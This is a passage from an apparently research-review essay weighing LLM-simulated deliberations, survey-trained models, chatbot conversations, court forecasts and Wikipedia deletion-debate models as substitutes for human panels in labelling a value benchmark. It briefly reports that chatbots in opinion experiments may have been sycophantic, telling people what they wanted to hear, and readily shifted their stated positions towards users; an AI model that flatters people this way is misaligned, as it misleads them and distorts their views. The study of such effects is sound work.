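Shao chose the comparison with matched participation after seeing the results. Shao's preregistered plan used all 100 groups. The 45 groups were also smaller, averaging 3.2 members compared with 3.9. Still, a second comparison based on the answers people submitted covered 98 groups and gave almost the same gaps (34 and 44 points), so the choice of subset probably doesn't explain the result.

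### Unanimous and wrong

The standard Wason puzzle probably appears many times in language models' training data, so Shao replaced its letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" and kept the logic the same. In reasoning mode, 99% of groups still reached full consensus, but the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%. Publishing only unanimous verdicts would therefore have removed almost none of the errors. The new wording also made the rule less natural, so the puzzle may have become harder as well as less familiar.

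Shao also ran the original puzzle with agents that could not see each other's messages. In chat mode, full consensus fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from communication. Communication also raised the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%. In reasoning mode, consensus was 91% even without communication, because the agents had mostly solved the puzzle on their own.

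The chat result seems to contradict the Korean debates, where agents ended in much the same place with or without each other. Both results would make sense if agents reach an answer independently when their model already leans strongly towards it, and follow one another when it doesn't. The Korean agents affected each other most on the single question that divided them, which supports this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

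Reminders also worked differently on the two tasks. In the Korean debates, a line stating an agent's position nearly stopped the agent from changing it. On the puzzle, an instruction to defend the assigned answer reduced consensus in chat mode from 99% to 82%, but repeating that answer on every turn raised it to 86%. A prompt that keeps opinions stable on one kind of question may fail on another, so maintainers would have to test it on their own items.

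Even the direction of the error may depend on the task. In a small exploratory test, Shao simulated a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. Before the discussion, students who had looked for jobs held different views from those who had not. The real discussions closed about three quarters of that gap, while the simulated ones closed only about a quarter when the agents were not reminded of their starting views. With so few students, the test is mainly a reason to be cautious about applying the puzzle result to moral questions.

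### A survey that measures shared reasoning

The third comparison uses topics closer to those of a value benchmark. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports simulations of 12 citizens' assemblies on subjects such as climate policy, healthcare and bioethics. The agents completed the same surveys that the real assembly members had answered before and after deliberating.

In these surveys, participants rate their agreement with a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about values and facts. They then rank a shorter list of policies. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for such data, asks whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies, and whether people who disagree on one disagree on the other. For each pair of participants, the calculation takes the rank correlation between their ratings of the considerations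 and the rank correlation between their policy rankings. The index is

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs)

Suppose two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.5 and their policy rankings at 0.1. The gap is 0.4, and a group in which every pair had this gap would score 0.2. If discussion reduced the average gap to 0.3, the score would rise to 0.4. People who oppose each other's policies can still score highly if they disagree about the considerations to the same degree. The index therefore measures how a group reasons, not which policy it prefers, so a simulation could match a real group's score exactly and still predict the wrong verdict.

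The study comprises 1,980 simulated runs with five agents each, across 11 model configurations. The benchmark paper *Can LLMs deliberate?* describes the same runs. A third of them were controls, in which the agents repeated the survey without discussion. In the rest, the agents spoke in two rounds. Some agents received only a request to deliberate, while others also received detailed norms, such as giving reasons and avoiding premature consensus.

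With the detailed norms, discussion raised the index by 0.029 among the agents, compared with 0.099 in the real assemblies. The average gap between the two correlations therefore shrank by about 0.015 among the agents and 0.05 among people. The effect varied widely by topic: it was about 0.24 for a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The overall gain was not statistically significant under a stricter correction, so it is uncertain whether discussion had any overall effect.

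The small gain may partly reflect how similar the agents were. Five identical agents would score a perfect 1 before deliberating, because both correlations would equal 1 for every pair. Groups of very similar agents may therefore have less room to improve than a real assembly.

In the survey answers, two assembly members were on average 18.8 units apart on the study's distance measure before deliberation and 17.6 after. Two agents were about 6.5 units apart before and 6.8 to 6.9 after. Flechtner emphasises that people came closer together while agents moved apart, but these changes are only about 4% to 6% of the starting distances. The agents began only about a third as far apart as the people, and that starting error matters far more here for a benchmark that records the distribution of opinions.

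The agents in the main study had no individual profiles, so their similarity is not surprising. In a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, Flechtner grouped real participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations and wrote a viewpoint for each cluster. Giving each agent one of these viewpoints raised the average distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but discussion still did not improve the index. Agreement on considerations rose about as much among these agents as among people in the real assemblies. Agreement on policies did not change among the agents, although in the real assemblies it rose more than agreement on considerations.

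Two features of the pilot make it a weak test of how opinions change. The prompt instructed agents to express their viewpoint consistently in the surveys and the discussion, which discourages change. The clusters also varied widely in size. On one topic they contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so a single unusual participant had as much influence on the simulated group as 14 others. A better simulation would draw agents in proportion to the number of people who hold each view.

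Simulated deliberations can have any of these problems and still produce realistic transcripts. The simulated discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of discourse quality, and a real European deliberative poll scored 2.98. In the Korean policy debates, sealed monologues also scored at least as high as real exchanges between agents for justification, concern for the common good and respect. Maintainers who read a few transcripts and found them thoughtful could not tell from this whether the verdict was right.

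### Where simulations have matched people

Some earlier results were more encouraging. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had agents play Democrats and Republicans. Like groups of real partisans, the agents showed partisan biases and then converged on more accurate beliefs as they deliberated. The agents' beliefs therefore changed in the same direction as people's, but on questions with correct answers. A model that has learned those answers may move towards them for reasons unrelated to persuasion, as Shao's agents seem to have done on the standard puzzle.

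*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared the DeliData chats with simulated groups on variants of the Wason puzzle. In both, discussion improved on the average starting answer more often than on the best one. Among people, the group's final average beat its starting average in 64% of discussions and its best starting member in 18%. For the simulated groups, the first figure ranged from 30% to 60% and the second from 7% to 50%, depending on the models.

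This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. A group that beats its best member also beats its average, so the first figure can never be lower than the second. Tak and colleagues also found that the simulated groups reached their results differently. The agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen at the start.

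*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of information on moral dilemmas and news topics. Each agent received only some of the relevant facts, and the researchers recorded which facts appeared in the agents' messages. After three rounds, discussions among GPT-4.1 agents had lost up to 72% of the facts that could change the judgment, compared with 22% to 38% for Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The measure counts only what agents wrote in the latest round, so an agent might still have used a fact it did not repeat. But final positions stayed close to what the underlying model would have favoured anyway, which suggests that the exchanged information had limited influence.

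Results for one model also may not hold for another. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), Qian, Tsai and colleagues ran leader elections among groups drawn from 748 people and then simulated matching groups. Some models reproduced the biases in people's choices, while others hid them and tried to compensate. Maintainers whose model matched their held-out panels would therefore need to repeat the check whenever they changed the model.

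## Surveys and deliberative polls: predicting answers and shifts on new questions

Simulated deliberations can go wrong in the starting opinions or in how those opinions change. A project can also predict these two parts separately and add them:

predicted verdict = predicted opinion before deliberation + predicted shift

Predicting the initial answer separately from the shift helps because the two tasks need different data. Survey organisations have asked the public thousands of questions, so a model can learn to predict initial answers from far more than 200 items. Only predicting the shift requires records of deliberation, which are much scarcer. The persistence baseline is the special case in which the predicted shift is always zero.

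### Learning from survey answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on SubPOP, a dataset they built from 3,229 multiple-choice questions in the American Trends Panel, a series of Pew Research Center surveys. Each prompt contains a question, its possible answers and a group of people, such as residents of the American South. The model gives each answer a probability, and training moves that probability towards the share of the group that chose the answer. The training data cover 22 groups, defined by traits such as region, education and political views.

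The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = sum over answers of (human share) × log(human share / model's probability)

This loss penalises a model most for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose. The loss is 0.31 if 40% of a group says yes and the model predicts 10%, but 0.23 if 10% says yes and the model predicts 40%. Training on it favours predictions that keep sizeable minorities, which matters for a benchmark that records disagreement.

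Suh and colleagues tested the models using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Predicting "very likely" when most people said "somewhat likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely". On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the error in the predicted share saying yes, so 0.09 means 9 percentage points.

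The first test used OpinionQA, an older collection of about 500 questions from other waves of the same Pew panel, which includes topics missing from the training data. The second used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs with its own methods and respondents.

| Average distance from people's answers | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
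| All answers equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

With prompting alone, the smaller model was barely better than a guess that spreads people evenly over the answers. Fine-tuning brought the larger model a little more than halfway from that guess to the human floor, which is the distance between the respondents and a random resample of themselves. The gains on the General Social Survey were about as large as on the Pew questions, so the models had learned more than the style of one pollster. The training data included no human answers to the test questions.

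Results here also depend on whether the target is the most popular answer or the full distribution of answers. A rival method, Modular Pluralism, picked the most popular answer on OpinionQA about 44% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary prompting. But its predicted distributions were further from people's answers than the even spread was, at 0.285.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to use the group named in the prompt. In human survey data, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. Llama-2-7B's predictions did not follow this pattern before fine-tuning but did afterwards, even for education groups absent from the training data. To match a panel's makeup, a benchmark's maintainers could predict each group's answers and weight them by the group's share of the members.

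Suh and colleagues found that training on a random quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. That quarter is equivalent to about 800 questions, each with answers from many groups, so 200 deliberated verdicts could not replace it. They could be used to adjust a model already trained on surveys. More survey data would help slowly. The researchers extrapolate that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce the Mistral model's distance from 0.096 to about 0.07.

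In the earlier study *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), a language model estimated public opinion much less accurately on new questions than on familiar ones. Kim and Lee fine-tuned the model on individual Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. For questions the survey had asked in some years but not others, the model's estimates for held-out years correlated with the real figures at 0.98. The correlation was 0.67 for questions missing from the training data.

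### Predicting one person's vote on a proposal

Some projects predict individual votes instead, which could be useful if the maintainers want to reuse a fixed panel. On Polis, an online platform for large public consultations, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. In a large consultation, over 90% of the possible votes can be missing. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) considered using a language model to predict the missing votes from each person's earlier ones. The predictions were reportedly about 90% accurate, with well-calibrated confidence. That accuracy would be less impressive if nearly all the votes were "agree". The votes are also quick reactions, so the result applies to predicting people's answers before deliberation.

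Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested a similar idea on policy proposals. Proponents of augmented democracy suggest giving each citizen a software agent that votes on many more questions than the citizen has time for. The data came from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the demographic details and choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices.

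The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and three of the others were right about 70% of the time. The models beat a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. This rule assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's, so it makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate. In those cases, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

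These figures are weak evidence about unseen items, because the test held out people rather than proposals. Each of the 67 proposals appeared about 130 times in the training half, so a simple table of popularity scores could also have predicted many of the choices. A benchmark needs predictions about proposals outside the original 67, which Gudiño-Rosero describes as a possible extension.

The same experiment suggests a more modest use for predicted votes, which is that they might make a very small panel more representative. Popularity scores for the proposals based on real choices from only 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the real choices came from a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10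 points. The models were also more accurate for liberals and college-educated people, so they would represent those groups better than others.

### Chatbot conversations as a guide to the shift

None of these models predicts how deliberation changes people's answers. The closest thing to a test of such predictions is Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of chatbot conversations with real deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. If a ten-minute chat shifted answers as a deliberative poll does, the maintainers could run chats on each leftover item and add the average shift to the first survey's results.

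Each participant answered questions about one topic, talked with one of six language models and answered again. Three quarters of them discussed the topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The association between the two had a p-value of 0.02 for 29 proposals on American policy and 0.01 for 36 on the design of chatbots. In the control group, the p-values were 0.46 and 0.26, so answering twice or talking to a chatbot about something else does not seem to explain the result.

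If the tests treated the proposals as independent, the p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.43 and 0.42, with 95% intervals from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger, because each set covers only six topics and the proposals within a topic are similar. Random error in both sets of shifts also makes the measured correlation lower than the true one, as Hewitt and colleagues note. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, before the chats, and opinions on some subjects may have changed in between.

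A correlation of 0.43 would be a weak basis for predicting the shift on a single proposal. It would reduce the typical error by only about 10% compared with predicting the average shift for every proposal. If positive and negative shifts were equally common, predictions from the chats would have the right direction for about 64% of proposals, with a range of 53% to 75% across the interval.

The chats did worse on the spread of opinion. They increased the standard deviation of people's answers by about 0.1 points on the 0–10 scale, while the original polls reduced it by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly in the chats. A benchmark that records the distribution of opinions could therefore get the direction of the change wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, telling people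 what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

Other experiments give some support to that explanation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations barely changed people's opinions, while the language model's stated position moved 1.2 points towards the other side on a five-point scale. A human opponent in a deliberative poll is unlikely to give way so easily. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations changed opinions even without instructions to persuade, and that the direction and size of the change varied with the chatbot's stance. One condition, labelled "not far enough", moved even people who had started out opposed. If a shift depends that much on the chatbot's stance, it may reflect the chatbot more than the question.

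Chats also cost more than they appear to, though less than a full deliberative poll. About 3,070 people discussed the policy topics, for ten minutes on average. At $10 an hour, the rate in the DEBATE experiment, that is about $80 in wages per proposal, or roughly $140,000 for the 1,800 leftover items. A short four-person discussion of each item would cost about $33,000 in total. The maintainers could use fewer people per chat topic, but the average shifts are small and would soon become impossible to distinguish from noise.

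In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt plan to replace many of the human participants with simulated users, after checking the simulation against experimental data. That would reduce the cost but add another step that could go wrong. They built their benchmark to detect harmful influence by AI systems, and they warn developers not to aim for a perfect correlation with the polls. They also have to assume that another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in a broadly similar way.

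On this evidence, an item's label should not be based solely on the average shift in a set of chats. That shift could be one of several inputs to a model trained on the 200 deliberated items, if including it reduces the model's error on held-out deliberations.

### What moves people in real events

A better prediction of the shift might start from what causes it. Goyal and colleagues looked for explanations in the college event of 2021, where they could match what people said in each room to the change in the room's opinions. They had 460 observations, each a single proposal discussed in a single room, and fitted an equation that can be shortened to

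room's shift = a constant for the proposal + 1.60 × support + 0.47 × support × justification − 0.46 × starting opinion

"Support" is how favourable the statements in the room were, and "justification" is how well the speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both are measured relative to the average. The 1.60 is the link between support and opinion described earlier, for rooms with average justification. It rises to about 2.1 when justification is one point above average. A similar term for the novelty of the arguments had no detectable effect.

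The finding about justification gives some hope that reasons matter in deliberation, but it is only a correlation. The scores are also imprecise. When four people independently labelled 40 statements for support, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. The language model's labels were about as close to the consensus as a typical person's.

The equation explains 53% of the variation in the rooms' shifts, but it can't be applied to a new item because its first term is a separate constant for each proposal, estimated from rooms that discussed it. An undeliberated item has no such constant. The constants differ by up to 1.3 points and represent a proposal's general tendency to gain or lose support, which is what the maintainers most need to predict.

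The last term compares rooms that discussed the same proposal, because each proposal has its own constant. Rooms that began one point more favourable than others moved about half a point less towards support. This doesn't imply that unpopular proposals generally gain support. Some of the effect is noise. The organisers assigned people to rooms at random, so a room that starts unusually high probably contains some people whose first answers were higher than their usual view, and their second answers will tend to be lower.

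The shift varied from question to question in the two Meta polls. In the 2022 control group, the variance of opinions changed by a similar amount on every question, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points across questions. Among those who deliberated, that standard deviation was 10.1 points. Deliberation also changed people's order relative to one another more than answering twice without deliberating did, on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023.

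### How a recommendation lost its majority

A student assembly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows other causes of opinion shifts that surveys before and after deliberation would miss. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) brought together 19 undergraduates for three days to write recommendations on the university's sustainability policy. The students took a preliminary vote on the second day, questioned experts and revised their drafts on the third, and then voted again. A recommendation needed 80% approval, and 16 of the 29 drafts passed.

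One draft recommendation, "Divest the endowment from fossil fuels", passed the preliminary vote. The students then added a five-year deadline. By the final vote, seven of them had withdrawn their support, and the recommendation failed. Four of the seven said their opinion had changed, and three said they had changed their voting strategy in light of the assembly's central question. *From Dialogue to Decision* (Poole-Dayan, 2025), an MIT thesis on the same assembly, identifies the same three main drivers of vote changes: edits to the text, evolving opinions and strategy.

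The researchers traced one student's change of vote through the transcripts. An expert had explained that fossil fuels were a tiny part of the endowment, so selling them would be difficult and have little effect. The student had already mentioned on the second day that the share was small, but had supported divestment anyway because it would raise awareness. The student changed sides after hearing more about a fact they already knew, so a model that had correctly predicted which facts would come up could still have got this vote wrong.

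The voting rule also made a difference. With seven votes withdrawn, at most 12 of the 19 students (63%) could still have been in favour. That is well short of the required 80%, but the recommendation might have passed under simple majority rule. The divestment vote shows that all of these causes can affect one verdict, but a single case from an assembly of 19 can't show how often each one does.

### What a model could know in advance

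Before a panel meets, the maintainers know the item's text, the briefing materials, the voting rule and who the members are. If they pay for a survey, they also know the members' initial opinions. They don't know how favourable the discussion will be, how well people will justify their views, how an expert will answer an unexpected question, or whether anyone will vote strategically. The strongest predictors in the college event and the reasons for the divestment vote are all among these unknowns.

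Good design can reduce some of these problems. Maintainers can forbid edits, which a benchmark has to do anyway because the verdict would otherwise apply to a different item. They can ask experts the likely questions beforehand and put the answers in the briefing, where a model can read them too. Members also have less reason to vote strategically if they vote on each item separately and any number of items can pass.

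Averaging over several rooms also helps. The college event had 56 to 60 rooms per proposal, so the effects of one persuasive speaker or one unusually hostile room largely cancel out in the overall average, which doesn't happen with a single panel of five. A model that uses only information from before the discussion can learn the average effect of deliberating on an item but can't predict the chance variation between rooms, which lowers the panel agreement ceiling.

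### Adding the two predictions

In an invented example, a benchmark includes the question of whether hospitals should be allowed to pay kidney donors. One model, trained on surveys, predicts that 49% of people would say yes before deliberating. Another predicts that deliberation would raise that share by 4 points. The sum is 53%, so the label is "acceptable".

| | Yes before | Shift | Yes after | Label |
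|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 49% | +4 | 53% | Acceptable |
| Truth, if only the baseline is wrong | 44% | +4 | 48% | Unacceptable |
| Truth, if only the shift is wrong | 49% | −1 | 48% | Unacceptable |
| Truth, if both are wrong in opposite directions | 44% | +9 | 53% | Acceptable |

An error of 5 points in either part reverses the label. In the last row, both parts are wrong but the label is still right, so testing only the final labels could make the two models seem better than they are. Deliberative polls record opinions before and after deliberation, so the maintainers can check each part separately on their held-out items.

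The errors in the baseline and the shift can also be combined. An average miss of 9 points on the baseline, like that of the best SubPOP model, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors in the shift are independent of these and have a standard deviation of 5, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²), or 13 points. A prediction of 53% would then give the wrong majority about 41% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the maintainers could publish labels only where the predicted share was below 29% or above 71%. The margin would have to be wider if both models erred in the same direction, for instance by overestimating support for liberal positions.

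Most of that error comes from the predicted baseline, which a survey can replace with a measured one. With 400 respondents, the baseline's standard deviation falls from 12 points to 2.5, and the sum's falls from 13 to 5.6. The prediction of 53% would then be wrong about 30% of the time, and labels would be safe to publish for predictions below 41% or above 59%. At 15 seconds per answer and $10 an hour, surveying 400 people on each of the 1,800 leftover items would cost about $30,000.

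Once the project has paid for the survey, predicting the shift adds little accuracy. Suppose real shifts vary across items with a standard deviation of 5.5 points around an average of zero. A predictor that correlates with them at 0.43, as the chats did, would reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 5 points. The error in the final share would be 5.6 points with the predictor and 6.0 with persistence.

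Most polls report shifts as changes in an average rating, which can rise without anyone crossing the midpoint. Measures of individual change can also miss people who start without an opinion. In the college event, "no opinion" answers fell from 14.0% to 3.2%, and Goyal and colleagues had to leave these people out of their measures of individual change. That drop of about 11 points is far larger than the 3-point margin in the kidney example, and in the Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors, about a third of the panel was undecided. To predict a majority label, the second model therefore has to predict how many people will end up on each side, including those who started without an opinion.

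## Courts, deletion debates and medical panels: archives of deliberated verdicts

Even a large deliberative poll covers only a few dozen questions, which gives a model little to learn from. Courts, online communities and medical panels decide similar cases year after year and record the results, so researchers can train a model on many past verdicts and test it on new cases.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

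The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court read written arguments, question the lawyers at a public hearing, discuss the case in private, and vote to reverse or affirm a lower court's decision. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to forecast these votes. The data contain about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. Stiglitz trained the model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the full term that began in October 2024.

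For each case, other language models condensed the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the hearing transcript into a structured record that included the questions each justice asked. The model used this record to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Votes simulated from those probabilities gave a forecast for the whole Court.

Stiglitz also reran two older statistical models on the 2024 term. Ruger and colleagues' model uses six facts about a case, such as its subject area and the type of party appealing. Katz and colleagues' model uses many more, including when the Court announced its decision. FantasySCOTUS is a website that pools people's forecasts.

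| Accuracy on the 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| Katz and colleagues, using only facts known at the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |

The model's lead over the base rate at the case level is less certain than it appears. The model predicted 46 of the Court's 56 decisions correctly, and "always reverse" predicted 41. The two forecasts differed only on the nine cases where the model predicted "affirm", and the model was right on seven of them. Nine coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The nine-point lead on individual votes is more certain because it rests on 501 votes, although votes on the same case are not independent.

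The model mispredicted 8 of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz suggests that it predicts the more common outcome when a case provides little useful information. A benchmark model trained on data in which one verdict is much more common could do the same, and most of its errors would then be on items with the rarer verdict.

Its probabilities were fairly good. They differed from the actual frequency of reversal by about 6 percentage points on average, and their average squared error was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain that every vote will be to reverse. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who gives every vote a 65% chance of reversal and would score 0.23.

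A benchmark model would lack two advantages that Stiglitz's model had. The first is data from the hearing, since an item that no panel has discussed has no record of what the panel's members asked about it. Stiglitz trained a second version without the hearing data and found that the data notably improved accuracy, by a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

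The second advantage is that the same nine people decide every case, so the model can learn their individual habits. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose language models on every case argued in the following term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later resolved on narrow technical grounds. A model can't rely on knowing the members' habits if a benchmark draws a new panel for each item.

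### Why later cases are a harder test

Stiglitz held out a complete term because cases from the same term share circumstances, such as the Court's relations with the president and the dynamics among the justices. With a random split, a model could learn how these circumstances affected the 2024 term from half of its cases and use that to predict the other half, which nobody forecasting the term in advance could have done. The rule of keeping related items on one side of a split therefore applies to time as well as topic.

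Changing standards also make old verdicts less useful. The Court's records go back more than two centuries, but Stiglitz started in 2010, when Justice Kagan joined, because using older cases might make the model worse at predicting the present Court. Stiglitz also reran the model by Katz and colleagues, using about 80,000 votes going back to 1946. Given only the facts known at the hearing, that model predicted case outcomes no better than always guessing "reverse". The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that recent verdicts are more useful than old ones.

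Standards can change quickly even when the rules stay the same. On English Wikipedia, editors debate whether to delete nominated articles. *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*, by Mayfield and Black (2019), reports that 64% of votes were for deletion in 2006 and 47% in 2013. If the nominated articles were of similar quality in both years, a model that perfectly reproduced how editors voted in 2006 would have been wrong about at least 17% of the votes in 2013. Some of the change may instead come from differences in which articles editors nominated.

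Extrapolated labels can go out of date in the same way. If the maintainers hold all their deliberations within a few months, a random held-out set tests only whether the model predicts the verdicts of panels from that period. To find out how long the labels last, they would have to give some of the same items to new panels a year or two later. If panels that meet at the same time agree on 80% of items, and panels that meet two years apart agree on 70%, the passage of time accounts for about 10 points of the disagreement.

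### Descriptions written after the verdict

A more basic problem with many studies of court decisions is that their input already reveals the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which examines the United Kingdom's Employment Tribunal, explains that most work in the field takes its case descriptions from published judgments. A judge writes the judgment after reaching a decision, so even the section on the facts may favour the winning side. A sentence such as "the claimant produced no record of the alleged warnings" strongly suggests that the claimant lost. Deleting the final ruling from the text doesn't remove such clues, and a model that relies on them is identifying a past outcome rather than forecasting.

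*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) avoids the problem by representing each case through the documents the parties and the court filed while it was pending. It also points out that archives of judgments leave out the many disputes that settle. A model's accuracy on these archives may therefore not carry over to disputes that never reached a judge.

Other leaks are harder to notice. A divided Court may take longer to decide, so the date of a decision is a clue to the outcome. When Stiglitz removed such information from the model by Katz and colleagues, its accuracy on cases fell from 75% to 73%, a difference of a single case. Language models can also leak outcomes through their training data. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began, so its training data could not have included the decisions. But if the models that summarized the case documents were trained on news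 of the outcomes, their summaries could contain hints.

A benchmark's maintainers could create the same problem by editing items. They might rewrite a question after a panel finds it ambiguous, or add a note on the main considerations. The deliberated items would then contain traces of the discussion that the 1,800 leftover items lack, and accuracy on held-out deliberated items would overstate accuracy on the leftover ones. The maintainers can prevent this by finalizing the wording of every item before any panel meets and giving the model exactly that text.

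### Watching a deletion debate unfold

A Wikipedia deletion debate starts with a nomination and usually lasts a week. Editors post votes in bold type with their reasons, or comment without voting, and an administrator then decides the outcome. *WiDe-analysis* (2024) explains that the article stays if the editors reach no consensus. A "keep" verdict can therefore mean either that the editors agreed to keep the article or that they reached no consensus.

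*Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) trained models to predict whether an article would be kept or deleted. The researchers drew about 20,000 debates at random from an archive of more than 400,000, and put each debate entirely in either the training or the test data. BERT, an early language model from Google, converted the posts into numbers for a simple classifier. The first column of results below shows accuracy when the model is given the complete debate, and the second shows accuracy when it makes a new prediction after every post.

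| What the model uses | Complete debate | After each post |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the more common outcome) | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| The text of the posts, with votes hidden | 85.8% | 73.4% |
| The text and the votes | 93.5% | 79.7% |

The second column gives more weight to long debates, which end in "keep" more often, so even the base rate is lower there. The share of the base rate's errors that each model removes is therefore a better comparison. The model that uses text and votes removes 75% of these errors at the end of the debate, but only 46% on average as the debate unfolds. The model that uses text alone removes 45% and 30%.

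Much of the accuracy at the end of a debate comes from counting votes. Administrators follow the majority in about 95% of debates that don't end in a tie, and a model that used only the vote counts did about as well as one that also used the text. This makes the task easier than DEBATE's, where the simulated agents had to produce the discussion.

Mayfield and Black's models were not given the article under debate. Without a discussion, they could only have predicted the more common outcome, so any accuracy above 74% comes from the discussion, which a new item doesn't have. A model given the article instead might do better than 74%, because many posts describe things it could check there, such as missing sources. Mayfield and Black did not test this.

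The first vote is unusually informative about the outcome. When it was to keep the article, the article survived 62% of the time, compared with 21% of all articles. Mayfield and Black suggest that the first voter may persuade the others, or that good articles may attract early support. The difference matters to a benchmark because a model could learn from the article to predict early support that reflects its quality, whereas the influence of whoever votes first is mostly chance.

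Who takes part also affects the outcome. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites earlier research finding that the mix of "inclusionists", who usually vote to keep articles, and "deletionists", who usually vote to delete them, strongly predicts the result. Editors choose which debates to join, and over the last decade of Mayfield and Black's data the average debate had only 4.3 votes. The same article could easily have received a different verdict in another week, which lowers the panel agreement ceiling.

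### Newer models and other communities

*Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) used more recent debates and finer categories, with eight possible outcomes on English Wikipedia. The best model trained on the full dataset reached an F1 score of 0.60 with the votes visible and 0.52 with them hidden. Another method, trained on only 100 debates, reached 0.65 and 0.57.

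That result is encouraging for a project with 200 deliberated verdicts, although the model could still read the discussion. The method's performance was also uneven. On Wikiquote, a sister site that collects quotations, it scored 0.44 with votes hidden, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on the full dataset.

Debates that ended without consensus were especially hard to identify. The model labelled them "no consensus", "delete" and "keep" in nearly equal numbers. A benchmark meant to mark the items on which panels can't agree would need a much more accurate model.

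A model trained on one community's verdicts may not predict another's well. In a simpler test with only "keep" and "delete", a model trained on Wikipedia's deletion debates scored 0.76 on Wikipedia but 0.43 on Wikidata, a related database. A model trained on Wikidata's own debates scored 0.89 there. Volunteers on both sites discuss deletions in much the same way, so a similar discussion format is not enough for a model trained on one site to work well on the other.

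Current language models can identify the outcome of a deletion debate almost perfectly without training on such debates. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 250 complete debates, after removing explicit announcements of the result. For each debate, the model judged one true and one false statement about the outcome, and was right 97% of the time. This task is easier than Mayfield and Black's, because the false statement named an outcome chosen at random from the three wrong ones.

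The same model was right on 77% of Supreme Court cases, or 84% when it took the majority of five answers. It also judged whether the side for the motion in 105 public debates had gained more audience support than the side against. It was right on only 59% of them, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few debates.

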